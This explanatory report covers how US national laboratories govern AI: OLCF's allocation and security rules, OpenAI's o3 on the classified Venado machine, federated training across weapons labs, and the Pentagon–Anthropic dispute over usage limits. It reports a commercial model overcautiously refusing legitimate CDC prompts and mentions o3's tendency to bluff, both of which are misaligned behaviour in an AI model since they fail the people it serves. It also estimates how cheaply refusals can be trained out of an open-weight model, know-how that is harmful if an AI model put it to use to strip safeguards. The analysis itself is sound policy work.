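Much of this process depends on what the investigator tells the laboratory. The export-control office reviews the investigator's own description, and OLCF's policy makes the owners of information responsible for classifying it correctly. This is partly sensible, because the people doing the research usually understand it best, but they also have the most to lose from a stricter classification, which would mean more paperwork and tighter limits on who could join the project.

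### Oak Ridge's computing policy

Everyone who uses the machines must accept the computing policy. OLCF's version 12.10, in force since at least January 2026 and still current in June, allows only work within the scope of the approved project. It also bans malicious software, attempts to bypass access controls and deliberate interference with other users.

The policy's most important rule bars users from storing, processing or remotely connecting to "national security information". This includes classified information, certain sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, and information about naval nuclear propulsion. It also includes information about designing or developing nuclear, biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction. Investigators and users are "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their project produces any of this information.

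The policy also describes the machines as holding only scientific research data, with no personally identifiable information as defined by the Privacy Act of 1974. This could cause trouble for AI developers, because the web text they use to train general models contains many names, addresses and details of people's lives. Congress wrote the Act mainly for government files on individuals, so web text may not count. A strict reading, however, would allow the virus team's genomes but make it hard to train a general model on Frontier.

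Users have no expectation of privacy. UT-Battelle may monitor everything they do and read their files and emails without telling them. It may also look at a user's information for three years after access ends. The notice in OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) also allows disclosure to law enforcement and to officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". If OLCF finds misuse, it can disable accounts temporarily or permanently, take back machine time, and pursue administrative or legal action. Unauthorised use can also bring criminal and civil penalties.

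These are broad powers, but the policy does not set a minimum amount of monitoring. For example, it doesn't require staff to inspect a certain share of jobs or read what a model produces. The investigator can't easily watch everything either, because a team member's private work folder is closed to the rest of the project by default. The investigator can, however, ask for its files to be reassigned.

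When a project ends, the team loses its computing access but has 30 days to retrieve its data, according to OLCF. Ninety days after the project ends, staff delete any data that remains. For sensitive projects, all data must be gone within 30 days. The team must also submit a final report. For the virus team, the most valuable result would be the new weights, which can be copied like any other file. OLCF advises users to copy their data to a location of their choice before the project ends. Once the team has copied the weights, the laboratory no longer controls who runs the model.

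### Export-controlled and military work

OLCF runs Frontier and Lux under "DOE Moderate" security controls. In US federal standards, "moderate" refers to the harm that a security breach would cause. The label describes how well the machine protects information, not whether a project is dangerous.

DOE Moderate allows export-controlled software and data. This mostly means technology with both civilian and military uses, which the Commerce Department regulates. As of late November 2026, OLCF was still planning to add "Moderate-Enhanced" controls to Lux. These would also allow health records and data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department administers ITAR, which covers weapons, other military equipment and the technical data needed to design, build or use them.

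The change would open Lux to a lot of unclassified weapons engineering. A defence contractor could simulate the airflow around a new missile or train a model on test data from a fighter engine. The present rules forbid both if the data falls under ITAR. Companies that pay for their computing time would probably benefit most.

It would not open Lux to classified work, which includes most operational plans and intelligence. It also would not lift the ban on weapons of mass destruction, so even ITAR data about a nuclear or chemical weapon would stay off the machine. But OLCF may have to reword its policy. The ban on "any national security information" could easily cover missile designs, and the policy's examples don't make clear whether it does.

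Military sponsorship does not by itself disqualify a project from INCITE, which accepts proposals from federal agencies and considers them regardless of who pays for the research. The armed forces could already support unclassified work on new alloys or weather forecasting, provided it met the programme's scientific standards. The new tier would change what data such projects could bring with them.

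ITAR would also require tighter control of people. A company generally needs a government licence before it can share ITAR data with a foreign national, even one who works in the United States. In its current rules for sensitive data, OLCF warns users that projects share the machine and that foreign nationals may be on it while their code runs. The system keeps users out of each other's parts of the machine, and a project can reserve the whole machine if it gives up the node-hours. Moderate-Enhanced would presumably provide stronger separation, although OLCF has not described it in detail.

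### Foreign nationals

Oak Ridge's computing policy bars applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and bans any work on behalf of their nationals. OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), from March, also lists Sudan, but its September 2024 agreement for principal investigators does not. The United States stopped designating Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism in 2020, so the lists that include it are probably out of date.

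China and Russia are on none of these lists. A Chinese member of the virus team could get an account, subject to the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026). This order, which the department approved on 31 March 2026, treats remote use of a laboratory's technology as access. It counts a person as a national of a country if they were born there or work for an organisation based there, even if they are now a citizen of another country. People who also hold US citizenship are exempt.

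How strict the check is depends on the applicant's country. China is among the department's "countries of risk", so the Chinese team member must fill in a detailed questionnaire. Other government agencies must search their records on the applicant before access begins, and a counterintelligence officer advises on the request. A US citizen at the laboratory or the department's local office makes the decision, and approval lasts at most two years. For applicants from some other sensitive countries, the search can finish after they have started work at a user facility like OLCF.

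The Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists emerging technologies that the department wants to protect but that export controls and classification don't already cover. The order has a tougher procedure for these. If someone from a country of risk wants access to a restricted area of research on the list, the head of the local office must agree to proceed, staff must explain how the access would benefit the United States, and intelligence officials must vet the person. An under secretary or their delegate makes the final decision.

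Frontier's users don't have to go through this, because the order exempts people who do research under a user agreement at an Office of Science user facility outside the weapons laboratories. The exemption makes sense for routine science, since most users bring their own projects and publish their results, and a review by an under secretary would be slow and expensive. It makes less sense for AI, because someone who trains a model goes home with a tool they can keep using and improving, whereas a physicist who runs a simulation goes home with data. For someone training a model, the computing time may be more valuable than anything they could learn from the laboratory's staff.

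The strictest new restriction applies to the weapons laboratories. A December 2024 law, which the order now implements, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of facilities at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that directly support naval nuclear propulsion. The Secretary of Energy or the head of the NNSA can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress's defence committees that the visit is in the national interest. The big open-science machines are at other laboratories, so the ban does not stop a Chinese or Russian citizen from using Frontier.

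In late 2025 the department also changed the timing of certain approvals for foreign nationals so that most come earlier in the process, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

### Argonne and Berkeley

The rules for Argonne's Aurora are similar to those for Frontier. INCITE uses the same criteria and the same committee for both, and both centres apply a moderate level of security. But each centre has its own user agreement, so a university with a project on both machines has to accept both.

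The department has a larger role at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose computing centre, NERSC, runs Perlmutter mainly for research that the Office of Science supports. The office's programme managers decide on the main awards and give priority to research the office funds, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Other researchers can apply if they show that their work is relevant to one of the office's programmes. Anyone with a suitable project can ask Oak Ridge for discretionary time, but NERSC's is generally not open to the public.

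The department's order on foreign nationals covers all three laboratories. Berkeley Lab requires a review before any non-citizen starts work on a sensitive subject, including export-controlled research and the restricted areas of the risk matrix. A researcher whose INCITE proposal fails may still get time at Berkeley if a programme manager there likes the project, but would still face the nationality checks.

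### Rules for models

INCITE's and ALCC's selection criteria cover the quality of the science and the use of the machine. Oak Ridge's computing policy and the order on foreign nationals govern data, software and people. None of these rules requires anyone to assess what a model can do before a project trains or runs it.

Some application rules do mention AI. The ALCC form includes an "AI Acknowledgement", which the department does not explain in its instructions. It is in the part of the form about reviewers, so it probably concerns the use of AI in preparing or reviewing proposals. Under a rule of that kind at the Genesis Mission, applicants must disclose any AI tools they used, unless they used them only to edit their own draft.

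The virus team could probably satisfy every requirement. Its genomes are public, so the export-control office would have little reason to restrict them, and vaccine research is not weapons development. The panel would judge whether the predictions were worth the machine time. The finished model might also be good at finding mutations that help a virus spread, but Oak Ridge's procedure doesn't require anyone to test for this before the team copies the weights to its own computers. An alert reviewer could still raise the problem, and the university or the funder might have rules for hazardous biology.

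There are reasons not to add one. Most scientific models are probably harmless, and a team can run an open-weight model on rented chips if Oak Ridge makes it wait too long. The computing policy also already bans the worst uses, such as asking a model to design a biological weapon, whatever the model's abilities. This argument is fairly strong when a team only runs a model that anyone can download, but much weaker when the project makes the model more capable. The ban applies to what people do with the model, and those who later misuse it may never have had an account at Oak Ridge.

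The size of INCITE's awards happens to give some protection against the largest projects. A training run with GPT-4's estimated compute would use about 10 million node-hours on Frontier, five times the upper end of INCITE's usual range. INCITE expects a detailed justification for any request above 2 million, so its managers would at least notice such a proposal. They would have no similar reason to notice a team that runs an existing model. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter fits on four Frontier nodes, and 20,000 node-hours would keep it running for almost seven months. The jobs might need an exemption from the usual time limits. The Resource Utilization Council considers these requests every week, but the policy doesn't require it to consider what the model can do.

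The Genesis Mission has people who could do this kind of assessment. Its Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds shared software and works with the science projects, has teams for "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security", as well as one for "AI Self Improvement", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The department does not say that any of these teams can approve or stop a project. In March 2026, a group of its experts was still working on a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users.

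The programme formally reviews its small projects once, after six months, when the department decides which of them may compete for a larger award. Teams must show, with measurements, that their use of AI could lead to a "transformative scientific capability", so a more powerful model improves a project's chances.

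## Leading models on the classified machines of the weapons laboratories

Classified machines are on secret networks and serve the weapons programme, so outside teams cannot apply for time on them, publish their results or take away the models they train, as they can with Frontier. The best-documented case of a commercial AI model on a classified machine is Venado at Los Alamos, where staff from the three American weapons laboratories use an OpenAI model. Most of the public information about it comes from Los Alamos, OpenAI and one journalist's visit.

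### How OpenAI's model reached Venado

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". These reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

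OpenAI's representative brought the model's weights to the laboratory in May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. Even a trillion-parameter model can fit on a drive the size of a phone, and the weights were guarded because a thief with the file could run the model anywhere. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet, so OpenAI can't update the model remotely as it does with ChatGPT.

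On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, a newer model in the same series.

The sources disagree about when Venado joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described it as already under way on 1 May. The announcement of 28 August dated it to "earlier this year", an odd way to refer to the same month. Most likely the move began by 1 May and ended before late August, and Vox gave the date of the announcement. If so, o3 did little or no unclassified work on Venado. Vox writes that "the system" first served a wide range of science, which is true of the machine, since it opened in April 2024, but o3 could have shared in that work for about three months at most.

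The move cut off some unclassified research projects. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install another AI machine, for basic science, in 2026. Vox expected two machines, Mission and Vision, to open that summer, one of them for less sensitive science. But Bennet's report on the two machines gives the NNSA's dates as 2027 and 2028, so some scientists who lost access to Venado may wait longer than the laboratory first planned.

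It is also unclear which model Venado runs now. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) mentions only "advanced reasoning models". If the newest model on it is still o3, weapons researchers are using a model well behind those that anyone can now pay to use. Every upgrade requires someone to bring in a new set of weights.

### How staff use the model

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU, and another 920 chips with only CPUs. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaflops. That is probably the FP8 figure with sparsity, since the figure without sparsity would be about 5 exaflops for these GPUs.

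Venado has far more GPUs than one copy of a model needs. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, but if a copy took up 16 GPUs, Venado could hold 160 copies, or run one copy on less than 1 percent of its GPUs and leave the rest for simulations.

Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Officials did not let Keating ask the model questions himself.

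Weapons simulations calculate, from the laws of physics, how a weapon's materials move and heat up. A language model on the same machine can help a researcher write the simulation's code, choose the settings for a run or make sense of the results. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, describes staff using ChatGPT as an interface to the simulations.

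Vox's further claim that the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons is probably true only in a limited sense, because a model can work only with what its users, or the software around it, give it. Grider showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes whose contents are so sensitive that the laboratory keeps them off any accessible network. o3 also does not learn secrets from its users' questions, because inference leaves its weights unchanged. The computer may, however, keep a record of the conversations.

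For less sensitive work, the laboratories use cloud services. Sandia was the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give employees a separate copy of a large language model, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Sandia runs ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, and staff can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions. In July 2025, some months before its dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, Anthropic announced that Livermore was extending access to its Claude models to about 10,000 staff. These services are easier to upgrade than Venado, but weapons designers can't use them for their most important work.

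### Who may use a classified machine

A user first needs a security clearance. The Department of Energy investigates the person's background and, with rare exceptions, clears only US citizens. Its "Q" clearance allows access to the most sensitive information about nuclear weapons, and its "L" clearance to less sensitive material.

A user with a clearance must also have a need to know, which means that someone responsible for the information has decided that the user's job requires it. A plutonium chemist with a Q clearance has no automatic right to see how a warhead's arming system works. The operators of a shared machine like Venado therefore have to keep cleared users out of one another's files, much as Oak Ridge does with its uncleared users.

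Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, unless the government has declassified it. If a researcher uses o3 to work out a new detail of a weapon's design, the answer is probably classified at once, even if the model was trained only on public text. The researcher couldn't move the work to Frontier, whose rules ban such information, or ask ChatGPT about it at home.

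Machine time is allocated according to the needs of the weapons programme. The NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme supports supercomputing at the three laboratories. University scientists can't apply through a public call for proposals, as they can with INCITE. An outsider would normally have to join a laboratory's project and get a clearance. No international panel compares the projects on scientific merit, so the people who set the priorities mostly belong to the same organisation as the users.

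The university virus team that could apply to use Frontier would have no access to Venado, but a cleared group at Livermore might use Venado to study the same mutations. Los Alamos lists "effective guardrails against biological threats" among Venado's uses. The Livermore group would have passed much stricter personal checks than the university team, but outsiders would know much less about what it did with the model.

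OpenAI has some part in these decisions. In January 2025 it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether these researchers could refuse a use the laboratory wanted.

### What the laboratories want from AI

Los Alamos named studying ageing plutonium as one of Venado's first classified tasks. The main isotope in a warhead's core, plutonium-239, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only around 0.1 percent of it decays in 40 years. But each decay knocks thousands of nearby atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom in the metal. Weapons scientists need to know when this damage starts to change how the metal behaves as explosives compress it. They have measurements from old and artificially aged samples, but no full test of an old warhead since 1992.

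Simulation fills part of that gap. Grider told Vox that his staff can take a weapon, give it a "disease" and "blow it up 1000 different ways". Researchers often speed up this kind of work by training a neural network on the settings and results of many earlier simulations. The network can then estimate the result of a new run in a small fraction of the time. Its estimates are usually good for cases like those in its training data but get worse for unusual ones, so researchers still need the full simulation for the cases that matter most. Such a network is separate from a chatbot like o3, although o3 could help to write and test it.

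The laboratory hopes to use AI for more than maintenance. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find an explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or one without toxic ingredients. He also wanted to make weapons components cheaper and easier to manufacture. Safer explosives would mainly protect workers, while easier manufacture would also let the country build more weapons or build them sooner.

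Los Alamos National Laboratory was more explicit in its fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, which calls for "acceleration across all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases". The laboratory also wants to use its data, including results from weapons tests, to build its own models on a par with the leading ones.

The fact sheet is a pitch for "sustained investment" and lists a contact in the laboratory's government affairs office. It is good evidence of what Los Alamos wants, but it doesn't show that o3 has designed or improved any weapon. The goals are rather different from the nuclear work OpenAI described when it signed the agreement, which was to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure weapons and materials. The laboratories would probably reply that a reliable, modern arsenal deters war, but someone could support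 the work OpenAI described and still object to faster weapons production.

### The model that the laboratories trained together

A model bought from OpenAI has a weakness in this work because the company could not train it on secret weapons data. Siva Rajamanickam, a computer scientist at Sandia, said commercial models "often fall short" on questions about the NNSA's work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. He led a project in which Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a language model together without pooling their data.

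They used a method called federated learning. In its basic form, all three laboratories start with the same weights, and each trains its own copy on its own data. At the end of a round they exchange the weights, and the software averages them:

new weight = (Sandia's weight + Los Alamos's weight + Livermore's weight) ÷ 3

If a certain weight is 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.7 at Livermore, each laboratory begins the next round with the average, 0.4. Some versions give more influence to sites with more data. The laboratories repeat this until the shared model stops improving. Nvidia's NVFlare software managed the exchanges, and each site trained with Meta's Torchtitan program.

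The method suits laboratories hundreds of miles apart because they exchange weights only once per round, instead of at every training step, so they don't need a very fast network. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which a modest 10-gigabit link can carry in about two minutes. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and an average of three rather different models can be worse than one model trained on all the data.

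The team showed that Torchtitan ran efficiently on both Nvidia and AMD chips, including those in El Capitan, Livermore's weapons supercomputer. The NNSA's computing programme paid for the project, and its executives at the three laboratories signed a memorandum that set the rules for sharing weights. The project produced a prototype, but the announcement gives neither its size nor any test scores, so it is hard to compare with o3. It is also unclear whether the prototype was trained on classified data. Si Hammond of the NNSA said the agency is "going to need" the ability to train on such data, which suggests it plans to do so later.

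Sharing weights instead of data can also reveal secrets, because models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to a user who asks the right question. The team is still working on ways to prevent this. With classified data, memorisation could also let people get around the need-to-know rule. A file system can keep a Sandia engineer out of a Livermore folder, but the engineer might get the folder's contents by asking a shared model that was trained on them. The laboratories might have to train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, which would remove much of the benefit of sharing.

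### Arguments for these deployments

Supporters argue that AI that helps scientists understand ageing weapons makes a return to nuclear testing less likely. The United States conducted more than 1,000 tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Its weapons scientists now check the arsenal with smaller experiments and detailed computer models, an approach that Los Alamos National Laboratory calls "science-based stewardship". If they lost confidence in a warhead, the government would have a reason to resume testing. Even many opponents of nuclear weapons would welcome a lower chance of that happening.

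This is a strong argument for supercomputers. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, told Vox that computing was "extremely primitive" when he started working on nuclear tests in the 1980s, and that his staff now do calculations he could only dream of then. The argument is weaker for adding a language model, because the laboratories went without tests for more than 30 years before they had o3. The public evidence that o3 helps is mostly what people at the laboratory have said, such as Grider's remark about demand. It shows that staff like the model, but not how much better or faster their work has become.

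Another argument is that the government needs to understand what malicious users could do with these models. A company can't easily judge whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, because the facts it would need are secret. Weapons scientists can judge this by asking a model detailed questions about weapons design on a classified machine and comparing the answers with real designs.

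The NNSA's work with Anthropic is an example of such cooperation. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it and the agency had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. The agency's experts knew which questions suggest an attempt to build a weapon rather than a student's interest in reactors, and Anthropic knew how to turn that knowledge into software. The classifier was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests. That is promising, but it may be less accurate in everyday use. Almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has a harmless reason, so even a low rate of false alarms would mean many more false alarms than real cases.

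Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have also worked together on biology. In one experiment, which involved *E. coli* bacteria that produce insulin, they studied how AI affects what novices can do in a laboratory. According to Los Alamos, they found that AI can improve novices' skills in complex experiments, for good or bad purposes.

These projects show that government scientists can find risks that a company would struggle to assess alone. But neither project depended on weapons researchers using a model in their daily work. The government could get most of this benefit by keeping a copy of each leading model on a classified machine purely for testing.

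### Arguments against them

The same tools could speed up the development of new weapons, and Los Alamos says openly that it wants this. Its parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators in 2026 that it would become "an organization focused on weapons production" and no longer just a steward of existing weapons. The agency has reorganised to deliver new weapons faster, with a proposed $499 million for the new programme in 2027, up from $305 million for the offices it replaces, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*.

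The total request for weapons work in 2027 is $27.4 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls this a 35 percent increase on 2026, but the comparison leaves out a separate $3.9 billion. If all $3.9 billion counts towards 2026, the increase is about 13 percent.

So far, though, there is little sign that AI is behind the faster pace. The NNSA finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early. In September it finished the first unit of a major part of the W80-4 warhead, 18 months early. OpenAI's weights only reached Los Alamos in May. The agency's slowest tasks also tend to be physical. Members of Congress have raised questions about its strategy for making plutonium cores, its construction costs and its old buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy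 Issues*. A language model could shorten the design work for a new warhead by months without making plutonium processing any faster. AI could have a larger effect if it made the components easier to manufacture, as Lang hopes.

Over-reliance is a more immediate worry. Grider meant his remark about dependence as a sign of success, but it also suggests that staff changed their habits before anyone could have known much about the model's mistakes in this field. In a discussion that van der Weij started on the forum LessWrong, one reader was alarmed by o3's tendency to bluff and hoped that the laboratory used it only for tasks whose results people could verify. Another doubted that a model as weak as o3 could cause a catastrophe. These are only readers' opinions, but the first usefully distinguishes tasks whose results people can verify from those whose results they can't.

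A researcher can check o3's code by running it on a problem with a known answer, or on data from an old nuclear test. A summary of several hundred old reports is much harder to check, because a reader can't tell from the summary that the model missed one. A judgement about whether an aged component will still work is the hardest to check, because the final proof would be a nuclear explosion. The lack of nuclear testing is the main reason to want better analysis, but it also makes mistakes in that analysis harder to find.

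The laboratories have other safeguards, such as small-scale experiments and review by experienced scientists, but such scientists may become scarcer. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the AI office at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory must be "intentional" about training young researchers, because AI can now do much of the routine work they used to learn from.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Most users of an open-science machine publish their results, so other scientists can find errors in them. On Venado, even a list of the questions staff ask would probably be secret. Cleared members of Congress and government inspectors can look into it, but AI is not among the examples of congressional concerns that the Congressional Research Service gives. Keating's visit produced the most detailed independent account, and he relied on what officials chose to show and tell him. (Vox's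 parent company also has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

Officials seemed relaxed about the larger dangers of AI. Geoff Fairchild, the AI office's deputy director, said he couldn't recall ever discussing the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. They aren't necessarily careless, since weapons scientists work under strict safety rules and may see o3 as just another piece of software. But a model that gives wrong answers in a confident tone is a different kind of hazard from plutonium, and the public can't tell how well the laboratory's rules deal with it.

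### Warhead research and launch decisions

No announcement about Venado describes a role for AI in launching nuclear weapons. Los Alamos designs and maintains warheads, and the US president decides whether to use them, with the help of a separate military system of sensors, communications and advisers. AI is also entering that system, for example to identify threats and suggest responses, but this raises different problems.

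One difference is that a president might have 30 minutes or less to respond to a nuclear attack, as Anderson and colleagues point out, while a weapons researcher can usually spend weeks checking a result. Under time pressure, people may accept a machine's output without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. During the Cold War, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw what looked like an American missile launch on his screen and chose to wait. The signal turned out to be light reflecting off clouds. A more accurate system would give fewer false alarms, but the officer on duty might be less likely to doubt it.

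The laboratories can also compare a model's predictions about weapons physics with the results of more than 1,000 explosions. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear crises, because the only two nuclear attacks in war were against an enemy that could not respond in kind. Models have to learn about nuclear war largely from theory and exercises. Keating mentioned recent studies in which language models playing war games recommended nuclear threats or strikes sooner than human players did. Those results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but they are little evidence of whether o3 can help study plutonium.

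Governments have also made more progress on launch decisions than on research. President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and former American nuclear commanders told Keating they felt the same way. The agreement doesn't cover the laboratories, so neither country would break it by using AI to design a new warhead.

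## Who sets the limits on a model the government uses

A company can limit what a government does with its AI model by listing forbidden uses in the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests or, if it runs the model on its own servers, shutting off the service. Which of these methods work depends largely on who holds the model's weights. In 2026 a dispute over such limits between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, led to two court cases. The rulings describe in unusual detail what a developer can still control after its model enters a government network.

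### Three ways to supply a model

Most customers use a model through the developer's cloud. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, so the developer can replace the model or close an account whenever the contract allows. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

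These protections can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

A developer can instead license a copy of the model for a government machine, as OpenAI did with Venado. Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that the Pentagon began using in March 2025, was supplied in a similar way, but it ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a copy in use. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything.

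Custody therefore gives the government most of the practical control. The usage policy still applies, but Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it. If staff broke the rules, the company would probably find out only from a whistleblower or a journalist. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model. Refusal would have some force because models improve so quickly, but the government would keep the copy it already had.

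The model will also still refuse some requests, because its training to refuse is part of the weights. Staff can reword a request or ask the developer for a version that refuses less, but they have no setting that turns refusals off. The machine's operators could train the model further to make it comply if they can read the weights file, though a licence would normally forbid this.

A laboratory can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less without asking anyone. Suppose 5,000 examples of helpful answers, each 2,000 tokens long, are enough to remove most refusals from a model with 100 billion parameters. Training on these 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single node of Lux could do in about seven minutes at 35 percent of its peak speed. Writing the examples and testing the result would take much longer. A government that trains its own model, as the three weapons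 laboratories have begun to do, decides from the start what the model should refuse.

| | Developer's cloud | Licensed copy on a government machine | Open-weight or government-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Developer or its cloud partner | Government or its contractor | Government; anyone else too, if the model is open-weight |
| Who can see how staff use it | Developer, within the contract's limits, and government | Government | Government |
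| Who can update or withdraw it | Developer | Government can remove it; only the developer can supply a new version | Government |
| Who can refuse a request | Developer, through training, live safeguards or closing the account | Developer, through training before delivery; the contract relies on the government to comply | Government; an open-weight model's original refusals last until someone trains them out |

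### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

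In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for different reasons. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but fully addressing his objection to surveillance would require new laws.

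On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking with a military software supplier. The operation's identity comes from media reports Anthropic submitted to the court, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether they could depend on Claude.

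On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military contracts, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

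President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

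The order also applied to the NNSA. The agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. A spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The review presumably included the nuclear classifier that the NNSA had built with Anthropic.

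### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because different courts review actions taken under the two laws Hegseth had used. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. If a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years and that private negotiations had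 stayed respectful. She concluded that the government had not met its burden of proof.

The technical case was also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Meanwhile, officials had discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos, which is hard to explain if they feared sabotage.

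Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the designation did not fit the law it was based on, section 3252 of the military code. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It does not allow the defence secretary to exclude a company from other agencies or to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

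### The appeals court's decision

The Washington case went straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation and ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act's definition of a supply chain risk, in section 4713, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to disrupt its use.

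Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

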